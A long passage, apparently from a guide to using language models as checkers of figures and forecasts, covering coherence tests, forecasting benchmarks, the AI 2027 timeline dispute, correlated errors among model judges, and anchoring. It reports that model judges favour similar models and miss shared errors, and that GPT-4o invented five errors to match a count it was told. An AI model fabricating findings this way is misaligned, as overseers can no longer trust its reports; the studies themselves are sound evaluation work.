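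With the 40% and 30% above, the trader moves both prices to 34.8%. If the event happens by 2028, the trader loses 0.138 on the first bet and gains 0.149 on the second, for a profit of 0.011. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the profit is again 0.011, and if it happens in between, both bets win and the profit is 0.232. The score is the profit the trader is sure of, 0.011. For two probabilities a and b that should be equal, or that are in the wrong order, it works out as:

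score = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecast that gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning scores about that much. Chances of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057, because the same gap matters more near 0% or 100%.

They tested eight models from 2024 on ten rules of this kind, using questions from forecasting websites and questions that a model wrote from news articles. The table shows five of the rules. The middle column shows how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, broke each one. The last column gives the correlation, across forecasters, between the inconsistency score and the Brier score. A high correlation means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

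| Rule | Broken by o1-mini (websites / news) | Correlation with Brier score (websites / news) |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| "A and B" fits within the limits set by A and B | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
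| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | | 0.62 / 0.49 |

The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. A second way of scoring the contradictions, in standard deviations, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from a small set of forecasters. They also describe forecasters rather than individual forecasts, so a good score can help a user choose between two models but can't show that a particular forecast is right.

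A forecaster can be consistent without knowing anything, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules. It breaks the last rule in the table (50% times 50% is 25%), a version of that rule with three events, and the rule that the chance of "A or B" equals the chance of A plus the chance of "B without A". These three rules best predicted accuracy on the news questions, but the third predicted it poorly on the website questions, with a correlation of 0.20. A checker with time for only one coherence test should probably ask for a conditional probability, since an uninformed answer is more likely to fail it.

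Making forecasts agree doesn't necessarily make them accurate either. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer related questions and then replaced its answers with the nearest consistent ones, as the trader does by moving both prices to 34.8%. The new forecasts satisfied the rule used for the correction much better, but they didn't reliably satisfy the other rules and weren't reliably more accurate. So a checker that finds a contradiction should send both forecasts back to the writer instead of averaging them, which would only hide the problem.

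Current models probably make fewer of the simple mistakes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%". This is an informal impression from someone with a stake in the field, but a checker can test it in a minute on the model in question.

### Forecasts of amounts

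Most forecasts in reports are amounts, such as a price or a number of deaths, and a checker needs intervals to test them. *QuantSightBench*, published in April 2026, tested models' intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles. One question was about the size of the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, which was 117.6 million ounces. The articles with the answers appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, and the test included only models whose training data ended before September 2025.

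Eleven models gave 90% intervals in up to three settings. In the first they saw only the question, in the second they also got a short background text, and in the third they could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the true value most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73.6%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. Each figure could shift by two or three points by chance, so small differences between models are not reliable. A checker that flagged forecasts outside these intervals would wrongly flag between 21% and 39% of the forecasts that later came true.

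Coverage fell as the quantities grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For answers above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Many forecasts that matter to governments, such as those of budgets and populations, are in that range. Asking for a figure in billions would make the number smaller, but the study doesn't test whether that improves coverage. The large quantities may be harder to predict whatever the unit.

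Coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6% but had no effect on GPT-5.1's. Search helped the weaker models most, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with it. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with search and between 76.0% and 78.4% with only the background text.

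The models tended to give wider intervals, relative to the answer, when their estimates were further off. They also searched more on hard questions. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. A reviewer can therefore treat a wide interval or repeated searches as a warning. A user with enough resolved forecasts can also widen the intervals by the conformal method.

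The benchmark may slightly overstate the models' performance. The paper gives three sample questions, and two of them have answers that were public before September 2025. One asks how much climate finance rich countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035, and they settled on $300 billion in November 2024. The other asks for the confirmed deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025, which investigators put at 260 that July. The researchers tried to remove questions that a model could answer from memory or by looking up a fact, but they missed these two. If there are many more, coverage on real forecasts is lower than the results suggest.

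### Models against human forecasters

A checker can also forecast the same event itself and compare the two forecasts. The weight this comparison deserves depends on how well the model forecasts. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the top one from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison with humans relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

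Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters hadn't either. A model that repeats the market price would therefore do well on these questions, but a reviewer would learn nothing new from its agreement with the market.

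Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20 points. On yes/no questions, a 20-point lead means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% less. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a user who wants a second forecast should choose a few bots with good records instead of pooling all the available ones.

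These results may not extend to conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect crime if a government adopted it. Policy documents depend heavily on forecasts of this kind. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the top superforecasters.

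### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Alexander wrote the story, and the group supported it with a numerical model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. Two months later, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The group replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025).

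The simpler version of the model extends a trend in the "time horizon" of AI systems. This is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. In the "superexponential" case, which had a weight of about 40%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then:

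months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds 45, however large n gets. The curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, and titotal points out that it does so from any starting point. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach ten years of work from the 15-minute start and from one of 15 nanoseconds. The forecaster Eli Lifland chose ten years as the threshold for a superhuman coder. The table counts a year as 2,000 working hours and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

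| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

If AI's starting capability were 60 billion times lower, the forecast date would be 13 years later with a constant doubling time, but only eight months later with superexponential growth. The superexponential forecast therefore depends very little on how capable AI is today.

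Lifland answers in the *Response* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on the level of ability, not the date. This removes the absurd result. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the superhuman coder would arrive about 159 years later than in the original forecast. But the original code didn't require users to change both numbers together. A Reddit user who changed only the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds still got a most likely arrival date in mid-2026.

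Extending the growth to its limit would have shown immediately that the horizon becomes infinite. It is harder to settle whether that is a fault. Both sides would accept world output as some sort of ceiling on revenue, but they disagree about an infinite horizon. titotal finds it unreasonable because, taken literally, it means tasks that would take a person forever. Lifland replies that the measure is relative to humans, so an AI that can do every task people can do, quickly and reliably enough, has an infinite horizon by definition. If AI reaches that level in a finite time, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. That argument supports some acceleration eventually, but not 10% per doubling starting in 2025. In the same reply, Lifland said his own intuition was that this curve accelerates too early.

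Comparing the model with past data would have revealed a more ordinary mistake. The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and titotal ran this part backwards in time. The result implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had estimated the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. The *Response* attributes most of the discrepancy to a bug in the code, and admits that the group hadn't tested the model's fit to past data before publishing it.

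Coherence checks would have caught several smaller faults. A graph on the scenario's website showed each doubling getting 15% easier, while the model used 10%. A later stage of the more complex version assumed a doubling time of 3 months, although the superexponential case had already cut it to about 1.3 months. A language model could find both faults by listing every value the documents give for each quantity.

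All three forecast checks would have missed a fault that was visible only in the code. In its write-up, the group fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, to predict when AI would match the best human score. The simulation never used that curve and instead ran on dates the forecasters had entered themselves. To notice this, a checker has to rebuild the calculation from the program, as it would to find an arithmetic error.

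According to the *Response*, fixing the faults that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found and making some smaller improvements moved Lifland's median date in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It maintains that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, which is reasonable as long as readers can see how much a correction changes the answer.

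Most of the uncertainty would have remained even if the forecasting model had no errors. There were only 11 data points, and titotal found two curves that fit them almost equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. A sanity check can't show which curve is right, so a reviewer should ask to see the forecast under several curves.

The faults in the model also don't show that its conclusion was far off. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. The scenario had its superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, it would arrive after 35 months, in early 2028. In the update, Lifland moved his median for a similar milestone from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to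 mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly further.

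## Choosing a checker that does not repeat the writer's mistakes

Two models that learned the same wrong fact can arrive at similar wrong numbers, so a second model's agreement does not rule out that error in an estimate or forecast. In the Grand Canyon example, a checker that also mistook the cement figure for a concrete figure would have confirmed the answer.

### How two estimates can agree and both be wrong

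Suppose a writer and a checker each estimate a quantity, and their log errors have the same typical size, s. Let r be the correlation between those errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The gap between the two estimates, in powers of ten, then has a variance of:

2s² × (1 − r)

If s is 0.5, each estimate is typically off by a factor of about 3. If r is 0.9, the variance of the gap is 2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. Its square root is 0.22, so the two estimates typically agree to within a factor of 1.7. A reviewer who judged the estimates' accuracy by that gap would think the log errors were less than half their actual size.

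A correlation of 0.9 is realistic. On the RealFP questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from two different models. The table applies these values to a quantity that the writer has overestimated by a factor of ten. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve with s = 0.5, and that the checker flags anything outside its 90% interval, which extends a factor of 6.6 either side of its estimate.

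| Correlation of errors | Typical gap between any two estimates | Checker's typical estimate in this case | Chance that it flags the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | factor of 5.1 | correct | 64% |
| 0.3 | factor of 3.9 | 2 times too high | 40% |
| 0.59 (two different models) | factor of 2.8 | 3.9 times too high | 15% |
| 0.91 (same model twice) | factor of 1.6 | 8 times too high | under 0.1% |

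This applies only when the writer's estimate of the quantity was wrong. If the writer had the right value but misplaced the decimal point while typing it, nothing would lead the checker to make the same mistake, and the first row applies even if both are the same model.

These correlations come from smaller models that don't reason at length, so they may differ for leading models that do. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the correlations, because every model would seem to miss in the same direction. But removing the suspect questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

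### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

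When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing a checker from a different company therefore does not guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

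Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A value of 0 means that the models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy.

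Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves. This is partly because accurate models resemble each other, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model). The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

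Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models acting as judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model had the right answer about nine times out of ten. A user who runs several checkers should therefore look at the dissenting answers, not just the majority's. This will produce more false alarms, because some model will often disagree with a correct answer.

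Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models would share mistakes in numerical checks, since a single tempting option can attract every model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the shared outcome raises the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. If a third of the questions resolved yes, two people who picked their probabilities at random would have errors with a correlation of about 0.73. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes, and the human figures were probably measured differently.

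Mixing models can still improve forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that leading models' forecasts on questions from a Metaculus tournament were highly correlated, but that the best way to use five forecasts was to spread them over four models. Mixing models may therefore help more on some tasks than on Fermi estimates, where the gains were small.

### A different model or a more accurate one

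*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain from a checker as the share of correct answers among those it accepts, minus the share among all the writer's answers. If a writer is right 70% of the time and 85% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. In tests of 37 models on nine sets of questions, the gain was generally largest when the checker came from a different model family than the writer, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The more similar the checker's own answers were to the writer's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

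The gains were larger in maths and logic puzzles than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A rough estimate depends on remembered facts, so a second model will probably help less with the inputs than with the calculations.

Choosing a different family can matter less than choosing a more accurate model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as:

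p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 30%. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is 16.6%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 14.5%. Replacing one of them with a checker that accepts 20% of false claims lowers it more, to 12.6%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

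The correlations in this example are averages within and across model families. Gorbett and colleagues measured them in 15 open models, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, reduced the rate at which both accepted false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, pairing across families raised that rate from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell.

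Lu and colleagues had models check other models' answers, which is closer to reviewing a report than Gorbett and colleagues' task of judging fixed statements. Together, the two studies suggest choosing the checker for its accuracy first, and preferring one from a different model family than the writer when two candidates are about equally accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. A user can ask two models, in separate questions, whether a quantity is above 500 and whether it is below 500. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The test misses shared errors that are consistent, as when both models accept "above" and reject "below" for a quantity of 300. It caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes.

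### Estimating before seeing the claim

Even a checker with different knowledge loses its independence if it sees the claimed figure first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

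Suppose a claim is ten times too high and the checker's own estimate would have been correct. If seeing the claim pulls the estimate halfway towards it on a log scale, the estimate becomes 3.2 times too high. The claim is then only 3.2 times the estimate instead of 10 times, which is well inside the 90% interval used above, so the checker passes a figure it would otherwise have flagged.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on questions that included either a high or a low figure as a hint, and the stronger models' answers consistently shifted toward the hint. According to earlier work summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models can resist a hint when they are confident but follow it when they are unsure, whether or not their own answer was right. This is a problem for rough estimates of obscure quantities, because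 a model has good reason to be unsure about them.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes adding a note with an attempt number and a randomly chosen low "prior score". The note lowered the average scores that seven of the eight models gave, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

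The second experiment is closer to checking someone else's work. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that another model had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. When it was shown a wrong label for 167 messages it had categorised correctly without a hint, it switched to that label on 17 of them.

An instruction to ignore the earlier verdict removed the average loss of accuracy on the message categories, but it didn't reduce the shift in scores when tested on one of the scored texts. Step-by-step reasoning made that shift larger. It is also unclear how much of the shift is anchoring in the strict sense. On one text, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so it may have reacted to the earlier rejection more than to the number. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*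 (2026) uses anchoring to illustrate how a study's design can affect its conclusion, with 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, hints and questions.

The number of errors a checker is told to expect is another anchor. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages with three to seven language errors each, and told them that each passage had either two more errors than it did or two fewer. These two numbers differed by 4, and the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher one. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed, but these models also missed many errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o had found only one of them. When Yang told it there were six, it reported that one again and invented five more.

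The direct way to keep the claimed value from influencing the checker's estimate is to leave that value out of the prompt. The checker gets the quantity's definition, unit, place and period, and a program then compares its estimate with the claimed value. The prompt should also leave out earlier verdicts and any guess at how many figures are wrong. This takes some care with a real report, because the same figure may appear in the abstract, a chart and a footnote. The checker may still repeat the writer's mistake if both hold the same false belief.

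### "Counting the Bandages"

A checker can also be misled about how reliable the writer is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with short financial briefs, each giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the drafts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, such as a number from the wrong quarter or one with transposed digits.

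The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. In the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each error let through lost 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) were faulty. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 9 of the 12 faulty drafts, or 22.5% of all briefs. By the time estimates in the prompt, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

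Skipping the full check was reasonable given the information the reviewer had. At a 3% error rate, leaving a brief unchecked loses an expected 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes needed to check everything. But the reviewer neglected partial checks. In a separate test, one lookup caught about a third of the planted errors and three lookups caught about half.

Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but looked nothing up. Wrong figures got through in 17.5% of the briefs reviewed with this instruction.

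Across all three versions, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. The 16 errors that got through were all in reviews where it looked up no such line. The writer and reviewer were both Claude models, but any mistaken beliefs they shared did not stop the reviewer from correcting the error once it had read the relevant line in the company's accounts. An organisation can get the same benefit by having a program require the lookups instead of letting the model decide how many to make. The prompt should also leave out the writer's error rate unless someone has measured it on similar documents.

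The experiment used only one reviewer model and one kind of task, and the prices in the prompt probably influenced how much the reviewer checked. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Lijo had planned to include the drafter's own mistakes, but the drafter made none in 140 briefs. When the planted error was another company's figure, the same number appeared twice in the brief. In a test with limited lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of other kinds.

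### Five ways to make a check independent

The table compares the main options, which can be combined. Any of the models, or a person, can make a blind estimate.

| Check | What speaks for it | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | Cheap; removes the writing session's conversation | Anything the model has learned wrongly |
| Different model | Somewhat different errors | Mistakes common to most models |
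| Code execution | Exact arithmetic that anyone can rerun | Wrong formulas and inputs |
| Retrieved data | Facts from outside the models | Errors and gaps in the source |
| Human estimate | Knowledge that models may lack | Figures the person knows little about |

A fresh session is the easiest option to arrange, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A fresh session found 27% of the errors with a precision of 32%, while a single review in the original conversation found 28% with a precision of 26%. The overall difference was not statistically significant. A fresh session did clearly beat a second review in the original conversation, which found 23% with a precision of 21%. Song first reported a stronger result, then excluded one set of reviews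 because the records could not be verified.

Code is the best choice for arithmetic because it doesn't drop carried digits, as language models tend to. But if the checker writes the code, it can repeat the writer's wrong formula. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes this limit by saying that recomputing a result "certifies the computation, not the answer". It also classes a second model's answer as "external but not independent".

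Retrieved data did best in Lijo's experiment, where the source was complete and correct. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested an incomplete one. Four models had to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. They saw summaries of both standards and, in some versions of the test, a line from a register of replacements. With a correct register, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the register listed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

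| Model | Caught from the summaries alone | Caught with the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. Labelling it as an unverified note, or warning that the register was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid. A numerical checker could fail in the same way if a database holds a statistic that an agency has since revised. It is safer to record the checker's own estimate before retrieving anything, and to keep both numbers if they conflict.

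Human estimates cost the most, so they suit the few figures on which a decision depends. On Spiro's forecasting questions, the Metaculus community's combined forecast was more accurate than those of the three models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 to 0.183. But the models were older and had no access to news, and the Metaculus forecasters were a practised crowd, so a single reviewer may not have the same advantage over a current model. People also tend to anchor on a model's answer and rely on it too much, so the reviewer should write down an estimate before opening the model's report.

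## Running the checks over a whole report or paper

A long report may contain several hundred figures, and many of them repeat or depend on one another. A checker that tests each figure separately can therefore raise a dozen flags for a single error. It works better to list the figures first, then rank them by how much the conclusion depends on them, run the checks, merge flags with the same cause, and show the calculation behind each remaining flag.

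### The steps, worked on a street-lighting report

Suppose a town's report recommends replacing 4,000 street lamps with LEDs. Each new lamp costs $300, lasts 15 years and saves 100 watts. The lamps are on for 4,000 hours a year, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. According to the summary, the project will save $2.4 million a year and pay for itself in six months.

The checker starts by listing every figure with its unit, what it measures, the period, the page, and whether the writer measured, calculated or quoted it. Models can skip figures, so an ordinary program should also search the text for digits and compare the results with the list. A figure that appears on several pages gets one entry, which makes conflicting values easy to see.

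Next, the checker works out how wrong each figure would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that the lamps pay for themselves before they wear out. One lamp saves 0.1 × 4,000 × 0.15 = $60 a year, so it recovers its $300 cost in five years, a third of its life.

| Figure | Error that would overturn the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cost of a lamp, $300 | More than 3 times too low |
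| Power saved, hours of use, electricity price or lamp life | Any one more than 3 times too high |
| Number of lamps, 4,000 | None |
| The town's population, given as background | None |

The number of lamps is the most prominent figure in the report, but it multiplies the cost and the saving equally, so it doesn't affect whether the lamps pay for themselves. It would be the first figure to check if the town were deciding whether it could afford the project.

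The checker then redoes the arithmetic, because this is quick and exact. The annual saving comes to 4,000 × $60 = $240,000, a tenth of the figure in the summary. A rough estimate is enough to test the hours of use, since nights average about 12 hours and 12 × 365 = 4,380. But the checker should look up the cost of a lamp, because the model's estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, which would matter here.

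The saving in the summary, the six-month payback and a chart of yearly savings would each raise a flag. The saving and the chart are wrong by the same factor of ten, and the payback follows from the saving, so the checker merges all three:

```
Claim:        saves $2.4 million a year (summary p. 2, chart p. 9)
Calculation:  4000 lamps * 0.1 kW * 4000 h * $0.15 = $240,000
Ratio:        10
Also affects: payback (5 years, not 6 months)
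Conclusion:   still holds, since a lamp lasts 15 years
```

A reviewer can confirm this in a few seconds with a calculator.

Running a model over the whole document many times is a poor substitute for this kind of organisation. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. Ten runs would leave a person with about 100 issues to read for one real find, and the runs might all focus on the same pages. The paper's tool, PAT, first divides a paper into sections by theme and gives the harder sections more computing time. Each agent reviews one section but can see the full paper, and a final agent merges duplicates and uses web search to remove invented references.

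### RoastMyPost, a working example

RoastMyPost, which Ozzie Gooen's team released in December 2025, does part of this for blog posts. A program splits the post into chunks and runs separate evaluators on them, nearly all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four of the evaluators matter for figures:

- The maths evaluator sends expressions to a calculator program and falls back on the model's judgement if that fails. Its makers say that it mainly handles simple arithmetic and doesn't always run where it would be useful.
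- The fact evaluator looks claims up with a search service. It checks only a limited number of claims per post because the searches are expensive.
- The forecast evaluator finds yes/no forecasts with a stated probability, has a model forecast the same event, and flags large differences. It can't test forecasts of amounts.
- The link evaluator confirms that a web page exists, but not that the page supports the claim.

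Splitting a text into chunks makes the checks fast and easy to inspect, but an evaluator given only one chunk can't detect that a total in the introduction contradicts a table near the end. The tool's makers attribute many of its mistakes to limited context.

Early users ran into those mistakes. One reported that the tool flagged the main thesis of a post as false and cited as proof the arguments the post was written to rebut. Another clicked through many flags and found almost none that called for an edit. Gooen thought the fact evaluator had confused the number of chickens or shrimp killed with the number alive at any one time in that second user's post. Writing down what each figure measures, and over what period, is meant to prevent that mistake. The makers call the false-positive rate significant but don't give a measured rate. They recommend using the tool to flag issues for a knowledgeable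 person, not to publish verdicts.

### How many of the flags are right

Published estimates of precision range from 6% to over 90%, mostly because researchers count different things as false alarms.

One of the higher estimates comes from Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*. In their checker, GPT-5 lists objective mistakes in a paper, and a second GPT-5 call re-examines each one and removes those it classifies as false positives. They ran it on 2,500 published AI papers for less than $0.50 each, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. They examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. All 60 papers had at least one flag that the checker rated substantive, so precision on an ordinary paper may be different. The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker.

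Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the reviewers considered 86 substantive. The false alarms typically came from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the checker flagged a correct formula. A reviewer can spot such cases easily if the flag includes the formula as the checker read it.

The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct, so it correctly fixed 65.4% of the mistakes. The abstract gives this share as 75.8%, which is the share of proposed fixes that were correct, an error that a reader could find by comparing the abstract with the counts.

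The lowest estimate comes from SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 real errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on it in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. Any flag that didn't match one of the 91 errors counted as false, even if it was correct. The two percentages imply that o3 raised about 315 flags, or nearly four per paper. If it had found all 91 errors with that many flags, its precision would still have been 29%.

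The papers in SPOT may well contain other mistakes, since Bianchi and colleagues confirmed more than four per paper in their sample. But the scoring rule doesn't fully explain the results. Son and colleagues had experts check the flags from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two withdrawn papers, and only one flag outside the official list was genuine. GPT-5 is newer than both models, and Bianchi and colleagues' second pass removed some of its false alarms.

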